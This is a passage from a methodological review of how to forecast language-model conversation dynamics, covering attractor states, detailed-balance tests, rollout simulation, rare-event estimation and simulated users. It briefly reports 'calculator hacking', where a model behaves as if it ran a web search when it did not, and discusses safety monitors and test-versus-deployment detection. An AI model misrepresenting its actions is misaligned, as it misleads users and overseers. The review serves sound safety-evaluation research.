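The widest survey of endings in other companies' models is *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026). They connected two copies of each model for 30 turns, with the system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) "You are a helpful assistant". They tried five openings, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and report that each model ended in roughly the same way with all five. GPT-5.2 designed protocols and frameworks and kept refining them, while Grok 4.1 Fast ended up producing word salad.

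Five conversations provide little evidence about the size of a basin. An ending that occurs in 55% of conversations overall would appear in all five about 5% of the time. The five openings are also nearly identical except for their wording, and readers of the post objected that their relaxed, vaguely spiritual tone could encourage mystical endings. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a weekend experiment with different results, in which pairs of Claude models argued over which was the real Claude or greeted the human operator.

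Readers also questioned whether the stated system prompt was the one used. In the published transcripts for Claude Opus 4.5, the copies immediately write as if they know both are AIs, but the stated prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", doesn't include that information. One reader suspected that these runs had used another prompt, which was still in the code but switched off. The reply in the discussion did not settle this. If the reader is right, the Opus 4.5 runs started from a different set of openings, so their endings can't be compared directly with those of the other models.

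aryaj and colleagues did try some other starts with GPT-5.2. A conversation about climbing ended with both copies repeating the same sentences about how climbing grades vary between gyms. They then wrote a system prompt that banned frameworks, version numbers, code and decision trees. A free conversation began normally under these rules, but by turn 22 it contained a branching decision procedure. This is some evidence that the ending is robust. In three further runs, which combined the ban with the topic of climbing, the copies stayed on climbing and discussed technique in detail. aryaj and colleagues see the same engineering style in the way these copies diagnosed a climber's mistakes. Under a definition that generous, it is hard to say which technical conversation would count as having avoided the attractor, and a share can't be measured without such cases.

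Their tests of OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish versions from earlier in training, suggest that basins can change a great deal during training. At one early stage, all five conversations locked into loops that alternated word for word. Much later, after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning (training by reward), four out of five became meditative exchanges such as "Just being. Together." With so few conversations, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%, so only the largest of these changes are certain.

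An attractor can also be strong but have a small basin. Some long conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o develop a mystical "spiral" persona, and one reader of the survey reported that once these personas appear, they reliably end up exchanging ritual language. Another reader ran about 30 self-conversations of GPT-4o from open-ended prompts and saw no spiral personas, so probably fewer than 10% of conversations from such prompts enter the basin.

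### Predicting the cluster from the prompt

An informal experiment with DeepSeek V3 comes closer to predicting which basin a starting point belongs to. The experimenter gave the model each of the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of chats and asked it to "feel into" whichever part was "most alive right now". Grouped by meaning, the answers formed five clusters, which the experimenter tentatively interpreted as attractors. The experimenter then trained a simple statistical classifier on a random half of the conversations to predict the cluster from the conversation's text, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

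The average result was a kappa of 0.505. Kappa corrects the share of correct predictions for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of correct predictions and p_e is the share expected if the predictions kept their overall frequencies but had no connection to the true clusters. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. With five clusters of equal size, p_e is 0.2, and a kappa of 0.505 means that about 60% of the predictions were correct. If one cluster held 60% of the conversations and the others 10% each, and the predictions followed the same proportions, p_e would be 0.4 and the same kappa would mean 70% correct. Always guessing the largest cluster would then be right 60% of the time but would have a kappa of zero.

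This held-out result is better than guessing, but it classifies prompts and does not predict a trajectory. The model wrote only one reply to each conversation, so we can't tell whether later replies would have moved towards the cluster or stayed in it. The transcripts came from the public collection, so DeepSeek V3 did not generate the replies leading up to the question.

The clusters partly reflect the subject matter of the conversations. About 20% of the conversations were close to pornographic, and they produced a cluster of "sensual" answers. Leaving them out would have shrunk that cluster. A null model given only each conversation's topic might predict the clusters about as well as the classifier did. The clusters also depend on the question. One reader suggested asking the model to describe its "current processing state" instead, to see if the same five groups appeared. If they did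 not, the clusters would be specific to one unusual question.

### When a chain has a landscape

The word "basin" suggests a landscape in which conversations roll downhill into valleys. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, turned this picture into a claim that data can contradict. They propose that every state f has a height V(f), which they call a potential, and that for any two states f and g

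ln(P(g|f)/P(f|g)) = V(f) − V(g),

where P(g|f) is the probability of moving from f to g in one step. (They include a scaling factor, here set to 1.) If f is higher than g, a move from f to g is more likely than a move from g to f, and the difference in height fixes exactly how much more likely.

Such heights exist when the chain satisfies a condition called detailed balance,

π(f)·P(g|f) = π(g)·P(f|g),

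where π is the stationary distribution. In the long run, the chain then moves from f to g exactly as often as from g to f. The height of a state is −ln π(f), up to a constant, so the chain spends most of its time in the low places.

A chain with two states that moves both ways always satisfies this condition. In the refusal chain from the start of the report, the long-run share of moves from refusing to answering is 1/3 × 0.2, and the share in the other direction is 2/3 × 0.1. Both are 0.067. Refusing is ln 2, or 0.69, higher in the landscape than answering. Every two-step cycle also satisfies the condition, because the logarithm for the return step is minus the logarithm for the outward step, so the two cancel. The paraphrases that alternated between two versions in the experiments of Wang and colleagues are therefore compatible with a landscape in which both versions are equally high.

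A model with three states may have no consistent energy landscape. Suppose that a conversation cycles from complaint to apology to thanks and back to complaint, with probability 0.6 of moving forward at each step, 0.2 of moving back and 0.2 of staying. It spends a third of its time in each state, which implies a flat landscape, yet it tends to go round in one direction. This violates the closed-loop condition, which requires the logarithms of the ratios of forward to backward probabilities to add up to zero around any loop, because a loop ends at the height where it began. Here they add up to 3·ln(0.6/0.2), or about 3.3. The three-step cycle of paraphrases that Wang and colleagues produced is a circulation of this kind.

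The closed-loop condition gives the landscape some predictive power. The ratio for complaint and apology, together with the ratio for apology and thanks, determines the ratio for thanks and complaint. With ten states, nine height differences determine the ratios for all 45 pairs.

### Testing the condition on words and formulas

Song and colleagues first tested it on a word game. A model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (counting A as 1, B as 2 and so on) and had to produce another, so WIZARDS might lead to BUZZY. Each call contained only the current word, so the sequence of words was a Markov chain by construction. They ran the game 20,000 times on each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used only 5 valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13, but GPT-5 Nano used 645, enough to test closed loops.

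They found 140 triplets of words in which GPT-5 Nano had moved between every pair in both directions. For each triplet, they summed the log probabilities of the moves around the loop in each direction. The two sums agreed within sampling error. They repeated the test on an agent that uses several language models and prompts to propose formulas for fitting a set of measurements. It made 50,228 moves among 7,484 formulas, and the two sums also agreed within error for its 620 triplets.

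These triplet tests are the best evidence for the landscape. They use raw counts and no fitted heights, so they need no held-out data. They can also fail, as they did for a control agent in which GPT-5 Nano guessed the next whole number after a random string and the program used the guess to generate a new string.

The tests are not very sensitive, though. GPT-5 Nano's moves were spread over 9,473 distinct transitions, averaging about two observations each. If every transition in a triplet occurred four times, the standard error of the difference between the two sums would be √(6/4), or about 1.2, so the test would detect only a strong circulation in a single triplet.

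The selection of triplets also excludes the clearest violations, loops that the model only ever follows one way, because their reverse transitions have a count of zero. The published totals imply that moves went in only one direction for about 96% of the word pairs with any moves between them, and for 93% of such formula pairs. Most of these pairs had a single observed move, so most of them probably look one-way only for lack of data. Song and colleagues also found that the one-way pairs were mostly compatible with the fitted heights.

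### What the correlation of 0.92 measures

For the formula agent, Song and colleagues chose the heights that minimised total uphill movement, with a penalty that grows exponentially with the climb. The differences in height had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed ratios. They fitted the heights to the same 50,228 moves, so the correlation doesn't test predictions on new data.

They calibrated the correlation with two controls. One sends each state's moves to random destinations, which removes any landscape structure. The other simulates moves that follow the fitted landscape exactly, which shows how high the correlation could be with that amount of data.

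| Task | Pairs of states | Correlation | Random destinations | Landscape imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Letters adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words beginning with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Letter sum divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

The tasks with meaningful states do better than the random strings, but the correlation of 0.84 is hardly a test of detailed balance. With only seven pairs, heights can match every ratio perfectly unless some of the pairs form a closed loop.

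A much simpler process than a landscape would also pass the detailed balance test. If the model picks each word g with a fixed probability q(g), regardless of the current word, then the stationary distribution is q and detailed balance holds exactly, because q(f)·q(g) = q(g)·q(f). This is the base-rate null model again, and the control with random destinations doesn't rule it out, because that control makes all destinations equally popular. A better control would redraw the destinations in proportion to how often the agent produced each formula overall. If the correlation stayed near 0.9, the fitted heights would reflect little more than those frequencies.

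Song and colleagues also used an automated search of 4,000 rounds to find an explicit rule, with 49 parameters, that calculates a formula's height from features such as its complexity. Of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.56% went downhill according to this rule, 25.83% went uphill and the rest stayed level. They report no held-out split for this figure either. With so many transitions, 49 parameters alone would not cause much overfitting, although the search also tried many forms of the rule. The choice of transitions matters more, because the more probable direction between two states is downhill by the definition of height, so a selection of probable transitions will mostly contain downhill ones. The 69.56% therefore measures how well the rule recovers that direction, and a rule as simple as "the next formula is a more popular one" might recover it as well.

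### A measured basin in the word game

In the same study, Song and colleagues measured basin size by running a ten-step chain from each of 100 starting words, including rare words and meaningless strings such as TTTTT.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that reached ATTITUDE | 89 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Average steps to reach it | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| ATTITUDE as a share of valid words | 68.8% | 54.1% |

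The starting words, the number of steps and the target are all explicit here, which is rare in this literature. However, Gemini did not stay at the target word after reaching it. It alternated between that word and DISCIPLINE, which made up almost all of its other valid outputs, so its attractor is the pair.

Song and colleagues did not forecast these shares, but their earlier transition counts allow a rough forecast for Claude. From each of the other five words in that table, including BUZZY and TURKEY, a chain reaches ATTITUDE with a probability of at least 93%, even if the first invalid word ends it. Extending this to all starting words would have given a predicted share in the high nineties, compared with the 89% that Song and colleagues found. This modest error probably arose because the new starting words included strings unlike any in the original table.

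A basin share like this applies only to a limited number of steps. For GPT-5 Nano, 630 of the 645 words could all be reached from one another, so after enough steps a chain's position no longer depends on its starting word, and no starting word belongs permanently to one basin.

Neither task is much like a conversation. The agents pass on one word or one formula at each step, as in a transmission chain, whereas a growing chat transcript can't repeat a state until the context window is full. Before then, every reverse probability is zero, so the ratios that define the landscape's heights don't exist. A landscape for chat would have to be built from labels that recur, such as topics or moods. Researchers could test it on recorded dialogues by counting how often conversations cycle through three labels in each direction, but they would first have to show that the labels form a Markov chain.

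## Running the language model as its own forecast

A forecaster who can run the language model needs no labels, maps or landscapes. To estimate what fraction of conversations will have turned hostile by turn 50, they can run a few hundred to that turn and count the hostile ones. Direct simulation makes no assumption about which parts of the transcript matter, because the model takes the whole transcript as input. A surrogate model (a small fitted model that forecasts without further simulation) is worth having only if it gives a better answer with the same compute, or gives an answer where simulation is impractical.

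If a share p of all conversations ends in some outcome, the share in n independent rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 30% outcome and 100 rollouts, this is 4.6 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many rollouts. A possible outcome may also never appear in the n rollouts. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of 300 rollouts fails, the failure rate is below roughly 1%, with 95% confidence.

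Long rollouts take more computation per turn than short ones because the model processes the whole transcript before each reply. At 200 tokens a turn, it processes a total of 9,000 tokens of earlier text over a 10-turn rollout and 245,000 over a 50-turn rollout. Programs can avoid most of this by storing earlier calculations, so the comparison below counts only turns, which slightly favours the long rollouts.

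### What 5,000 turns can buy

Suppose that 30% of conversations fail by turn 50, at a constant hazard of 0.71% per turn. Two teams have 5,000 turns each. The first runs 100 conversations to turn 50 and counts the failures, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The second runs 500 conversations to turn 10, estimates the hazard and extrapolates to turn 50.

The second team's surrogate is exactly right in this example, but its estimate still has a standard error of 4.3 points, only slightly smaller than the error from counting. The precision of a hazard estimate depends mainly on how many failures the team has seen, and that number is similar under both budgets, about 30 in the long rollouts and 34 in the short ones. If the surrogate is slightly wrong and its forecasts are off by more than 1.7 points on average, counting is more accurate.

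A surrogate should do better when the states recur, because each transcript then contains many examples of the same transition. For the refusal chain from the start of the report, counting refusals at turn 50 in 100 rollouts gives a standard error of 4.7 points. A chain fitted to 500 ten-turn rollouts estimates the long-run share of refusals with a standard error of about 1.7 points. But averaging the 100 rollouts over turns 11 to 50 also gives a standard error of 1.7 points, and this is reasonable because the opening has almost no influence after ten turns.

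### Extrapolating beyond the recorded turns

These examples assume the surrogate has the right form. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value each turn. A team that records ten turns and fits a constant hazard would make the following forecasts.

| By turn | True share of failures | Constant-hazard forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 28% |
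| 100 | 9.5% | 48% |

The fit matches the data at turn 10 but is five times too high at turn 100. The team might not notice the problem from 500 ten-turn rollouts. It would see about 20 failures in the first five turns and 12 in the next five, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

More ten-turn rollouts would reveal that the hazard falls, but no number of them could show whether it keeps falling after turn 10. If it kept falling in the same way, 9.5% of conversations would fail by turn 100, compared with 34% if it stayed at its turn-10 value of 0.39%.

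A few long rollouts can distinguish a constant hazard from a falling one. In ten conversations of 100 turns, the constant-hazard fit predicts about five failures, while the process with the falling hazard produces about one. A surrogate for very long horizons therefore saves money only after someone has paid for enough long runs to check it. Perez and colleagues had such runs to check their forecast of generation 50, which they made from the first 10 generations of their chains.

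### Small changes and single conversations

Counting outcomes across rollouts forecasts how often each outcome occurs, but not the course of a single conversation. Greedy decoding can make a single conversation repeatable, but its outcome can still depend on small differences in wording or formatting. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested greedy decoding with committees of five agents, all running the same small Qwen model, that discussed a policy choice for 20 rounds. Reruns were identical. The researchers also gave the committees 20 versions of each scenario (the original, ten rephrasings and nine changes of formatting) with the same facts and options. The committees' preferences moved apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. When the agents judged without discussion, the wording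 often mattered less.

In physics, a system is chaotic if tiny differences grow exponentially. The growth rate is the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, so a small difference is multiplied by e^λ each round. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which applies chaos theory to language models, calls a positive λ a defining signature of chaos.

Shimao and colleagues estimated a similar index by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the average distance between committees over rounds 3 to 20. The table gives their results for one health-policy scenario, run on commercial models at temperature 0. These committees all received the same prompt, but their reruns still differed. The last row is a null model in which each committee's preferences take independent random steps.

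| Committee | Fitted slope per round |
|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.022 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.095 |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 |
| Independent random steps | 0.051 |

In the null model, the distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, not exponentially, but the fitted line still has a positive slope. Two of the four committees have almost exactly the same slope. Growth in direct proportion to the number of rounds would give a slope of 0.102, higher than all four. The slopes are therefore not evidence of exponential growth. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos, and their finding about wording doesn't depend on the slopes, because only the wording differed between the runs in that experiment.

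A follow-up study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), suggests that a small change is more likely to alter the text when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai slightly changed one agent's activations while it was writing. The text changed within ten tokens in 11.8% of 5,120 trials with near-ties, and in none of 2,560 trials where the most likely token had a clear lead. They followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. Four led to a different preference or decision, and three of those four changed the final decision. They chose the 15 cases deliberately, so the results show that a single token can change the outcome but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

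A surrogate that tracks only a label such as "favours option A" can't forecast which path a conversation will take, because it has no information about near-ties between tokens. It can still forecast how often each outcome occurs. Under greedy decoding, this is the share of wordings that lead to each recommendation, which a random sample of 100 wordings estimates to within five percentage points.

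### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

OpenAI ran the largest test of direct simulation as a forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

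Over three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation is easy to achieve because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A natural baseline assumes that each rate is unchanged from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but did no better on average log score. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation did better in 8. Simulation therefore gives real information about changes in rates, but adds noise where rates change little.

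The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which more samples would not have fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

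The simulation produced only one reply per conversation, and real users had already written the earlier messages, so it did not forecast turn 50 from turn 1. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

When a new version of a model is released, a chain fitted to the old version's transcripts can only give the old version's rates. Simulation uses the new version itself, but it has to be repeated for every release.

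### Rare outcomes

Counting works badly for rare outcomes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that reliably measuring the probability of a 1-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples. Even a million samples would contain only about ten cases, so the result would typically be off by about a third. If each sample were a 50-turn conversation, the model would have to generate 50 million turns. OpenAI's method has the same limit, and Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million.

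One remedy is to make the model produce harmful replies more often and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) steered a model's activations towards harmful replies and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. A reply with a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the steered model has a weight of 0.001. The weighted average matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer.

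Angell and colleagues tested single replies. They also outline a version for conversations, which would need a simulated user as well. In that version, the weights from successive turns multiply, and their product becomes very uneven across samples. If the square of the weight averages 1.1 for one turn, the square of the product averages 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, over 50 independent turns. The effective sample size shrinks by the same factor.

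Liu and colleagues keep the original model and change which texts it continues. Their program starts many texts at once and periodically sorts the unfinished ones into groups by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies texts in the sparse groups, drops some from the crowded ones and adjusts the texts' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the texts, but its efficiency depends heavily on the sorting. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best method needed half as many samples as plain counting. Sorting by a toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many, and random sorting 5.6 times.

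This suggests a safer way to use a surrogate. Researchers could use a Markov chain fitted to short transcripts to choose which unfinished conversations to copy, while the language model still generates every turn. Errors in the chain would make the forecast less precise but would not bias it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do extrapolate from small samples. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model shows a given behaviour, such as revealing how to make a dangerous chemical. They then forecast the highest p among far more queries than they had tested. Their formula is

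−ln(−ln p) = α + β·ln n,

where n is the number of queries, and the constants α and β come from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. The table shows a made-up case in which −ln p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Its probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

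A developer who tested 1,000 queries would see almost nothing wrong, yet the trend warns of a serious failure somewhere among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. A log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The forecasts succeeded on held-out queries, although their errors were large in absolute terms.

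The method doesn't carry over to longer conversations, because it extrapolates over the number of queries and assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the old ones. Turn 100 of a conversation doesn't come from the same distribution as turn 10. Even for single queries, the assumption is hard to meet. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

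### Untried pairings, live warnings and closed models

Twenty language models can form 190 pairs. Running 100 fifty-turn conversations for each pair would take 950,000 turns, so predicting the pairs with a surrogate, from one set of measurements per model, would save a great deal of computation. Ko and Geiping's dominance scores partly carried over to new pairs, which is encouraging. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proposes a model of group discussion that has a suitable form for such a surrogate. Each agent has a hidden anchor, a belief that keeps influencing its stated opinion, and the group settles somewhere between its members' anchors. This model of discussion could forecast a new group only if each agent's anchor stayed the same whoever else was in the discussion.

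The committees studied by Shimao and colleagues show how such a forecast can fail. Assigning roles raised the fitted slope by 0.032, and mixing models raised it by 0.073. A surrogate that added the two effects would predict a slope of 0.127 for a mixed committee with roles, but the measured slope was 0.052. The gap is large, although each figure comes from only about 20 runs.

Surrogates are faster than rollouts for live monitoring. A monitor using 100 rollouts would need to generate 4,000 turns at turn 10 to estimate the state of a conversation at turn 50, and another 3,900 to update the estimate at turn 11. SafetyDrift's monitor only looks up a number in a table, though its warnings may be no better than the task's base rate.

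Asking a language model to predict what will happen next takes less compute than full rollouts, but still a lot. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a model predict the consequences of each action an agent proposed. When the predictions could block actions in digital office tasks, safety scores rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but token use was 6.3 times as high. When the agent received the predictions only as advice, safety rose for two models and fell for two. The predictions were much less reliable further ahead. Some of the safety gains remained after the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit probably came from making the agent reconsider, not from foresight.

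Forecasting a closed model doesn't always require a surrogate. Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's weights, but plain rollouts only require sending it messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated rare behaviour in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from prompts and replies alone. Its program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, varies them and repeats. The estimated probability of the target behaviour is the product of the shares of prompts that pass each stage and the share of the last set that shows the behaviour. For example, if a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages and 30% of the last set shows the behaviour, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

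The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations for excessively long replies. However, it builds its prompts from random points in another model's token space, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour. A surrogate is the only option for someone who has old transcripts but can no longer query the model, for instance because the company has withdrawn it.

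### Simulated users and leading instructions

Unlike self-play, chat involves a person, whom most simulations replace with a second language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were too polite and gave too much information at once. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

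More rollouts reduce sampling error but can't remove a bias of 14 points, and after about a dozen rollouts the sampling error is smaller than the bias. Better instructions don't necessarily help either. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated user's prompt based on their findings, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The direction of the bias also varies. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the language model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to nine points. A surrogate fitted to simulated conversations inherits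 the simulator's bias, so it has an advantage here only if researchers fit it to transcripts of real users.

Rollouts also depend on what the experimenter tells the models. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 studies that use groups of language models to simulate human society. It found that 50.6% of the prompts predetermined the outcome by constraining the agents too tightly. One study of fake news, for example, told its agents to show confirmation bias. Leading models correctly identified the experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. The audit also repeated five experiments under stricter rules, including more neutral instructions. The reported effects, such as the decay of messages in a game of telephone, often vanished or reversed.

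The audit concerns claims about people, but the problem also affects forecasts about the models themselves. If an instruction causes the behaviour, a thousand rollouts with that instruction will reproduce it but forecast poorly for users who never write the instruction. Starting from real conversations reduces the risk. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for their simulated replies was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

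## What a testable dynamical model would have to state

A forecast tests a model only if someone writes it down before seeing the data. Pre-registration, which means publishing the forecast and the method of analysis in advance, is rare in this literature. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) pre-registered a forecast from a theory about groups of agents. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, knowing each position's payoff and where their neighbours were. A target position gave a control bonus γ, while payoffs elsewhere rose to a peak of 12g far from the target. The theory predicted that the agents' average distance from the target would be proportional to V·g/γ, where V is the variance of their positions.

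Before the runs, Qian published the range of results that would count as success and a rule that the theory applied only if V was at least 5.31. If fewer than six of the nine combinations of g and γ qualified, the verdict would be "cannot answer". The agents bunched together so tightly that V never exceeded 4.85 in 72 runs, so no combination qualified and the verdict was "cannot answer". Without the rule, Qian could have presented the same data as a refutation, or made excuses for the theory afterwards.

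Even so, one of the other tests needed a noise level calculated from the qualifying combinations, and there weren't any. Trying out the analysis on invented data with no qualifying combinations would have exposed this gap in the plan.

### What to fix before the data arrive

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| The state, the program or judge that labels it, and the labelling error | An analyst who can redefine "looping" after reading the transcripts can make almost any forecast come true. |
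| The model version, instructions, temperature, openings and number of turns | Otherwise the forecaster can dismiss any miss as a special case. |
| A number with an interval | "Drift stays bounded" fits nearly every finite record. |
| The null model and at least one dynamical rival | A correct forecast is weak evidence if simpler models make it too. |
| The score | A model can win on average error and lose on the log score. |
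| The result that counts as failure, and the result that settles nothing | Without both, a miss becomes a reason to adjust the model. |

The model can forecast when a change will happen as well as a share. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, derive a formula for the point at which a model's output tips from good to bad. If that point were calculated before the run, the error could be measured. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) provides one way to score such forecasts. It tests forecasts of 682 AI training runs and divides their error by the error of repeating the last observed value, which shows whether a forecast beats that null model.

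Qian's results also show why the null model belongs on the list. Qian concludes that the agents behaved as a system of discrete attractors, because they ended up near the target or the peak, with little in between. A much simpler account, that each agent picks the position with the highest payoff in the table it was shown, correctly predicts the majority outcome in all nine combinations. It fails only for a few runs in the three combinations where the peak's payoff was between 1.3 and 1.5 times the target's, so only those runs need a dynamical explanation. In one of these combinations, seven runs finished at or near the peak and the eighth at the target.

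### Finding an attractor in noise

Suppose that a conversation wanders at random. Each message moves it by an independent random step in a space of 384 numbers, and nothing pulls it anywhere. An analyst plots its 20 turns along the direction in which it varies most, which is the first principal component. In a space with so many dimensions, this direction accounts for about 61% of the variance, and the position along it follows half a cosine wave:

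position at turn t ≈ A·cos(π(t − ½)/20),

where A is a constant. The curve flattens at both ends, and the last step is only about 16% as long as the middle one. The conversation therefore appears to leave its opening, speed up and settle at an endpoint, although the data contain no attractor.

Ko and Geiping recorded debates and reported several versions of their analysis. Comparing these versions shows how much such choices matter with real text.

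| Quantity | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of Gemini Flash's messages across topics, first to last turn | Falls by 40% (all 384 numbers) | Grows to 5.7 times its size (two principal components) |
| Average contraction between debating models | 23.6% (calculated topic by topic) | 44.0% (endpoints averaged over topics first) |
| Average contraction with a second embedding | 26.5% (all 768 numbers) | 46.8% (two principal components) |

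Averaging over topics first also reversed the direction of dominance in 7 of the 17 pairs. The average contraction depends heavily on the projection, but switching to the second embedding (a different program for turning text into numbers) changed it by only three points. Ko and Geiping based their main claims on the full space and the topic-by-topic calculation, which give the smaller contraction.

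The number of clusters is another free choice. Standard methods such as k-means will divide any data, even pure noise, into as many clusters as the analyst asks for. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, the DeepSeek V3 experiment described earlier, compressed the model's answers to 50 dimensions and tried several methods of choosing the number. Agreement between these methods is only weak support for the number chosen, because they all use the same compressed data.

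The analyst must also choose a cut-off for what counts as an "endpoint", since every recording has a last turn. Two embeddings, three projections, four numbers of clusters and three cut-offs give 72 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97.5%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

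Three remedies are cheap:

- **Freeze the choices on pilot data.** The analyst can explore freely in a small set of conversations, then fix every setting and discard that set.
- **Shuffle the turns.** Randomly reordering the labels within each conversation removes the dynamics but keeps each conversation's overall mix. In the earlier example of weapons and medicines, shuffled labels would still give a trace of 1.19, so a real trace of 1.19 would be no evidence of carry-over. Running the whole analysis on simulated random walks gives a similar baseline for maps and clusters.
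- **Measure the state in a second way.** This could be another embedding, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. A result that appears with only one measure may belong to the measure.

Counting turns as independent observations also produces false findings. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, uses a standard formula for the effective number of observations,

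n_eff = n·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one turn and the next. For running totals, with a ρ of 0.928, 11,639 turns were worth about 435 independent ones. Of 81 associations that looked significant when Schessl pooled all the turns, 34 disappeared after a correction that included resampling whole conversations. The data came from only five users, so even the conversations were not fully independent. In the protocol below, each conversation counts once in each test.

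### A protocol for self-play

The protocol below is similar in scale to Anthropic's self-play experiments. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of those experiments, reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4 (about 35%) and performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%). A state defined by one topic may not suit the next model, so the protocol tracks whether a conversation is looping or open. The rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

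1. **Pilot.** Two copies of one model talk freely in 50 conversations of 60 turns. The researchers use these to settle the label, for example that a message is looping if it contains no complete sentence or takes 80% of its words from the same copy's previous message. They check 500 labels by hand, publish the rules and set these conversations aside.

2. **Fit.** They run 600 new conversations for 20 turns and count transitions. Suppose that an open conversation starts looping with probability 0.04 per turn and a looping one opens up again with probability 0.02.

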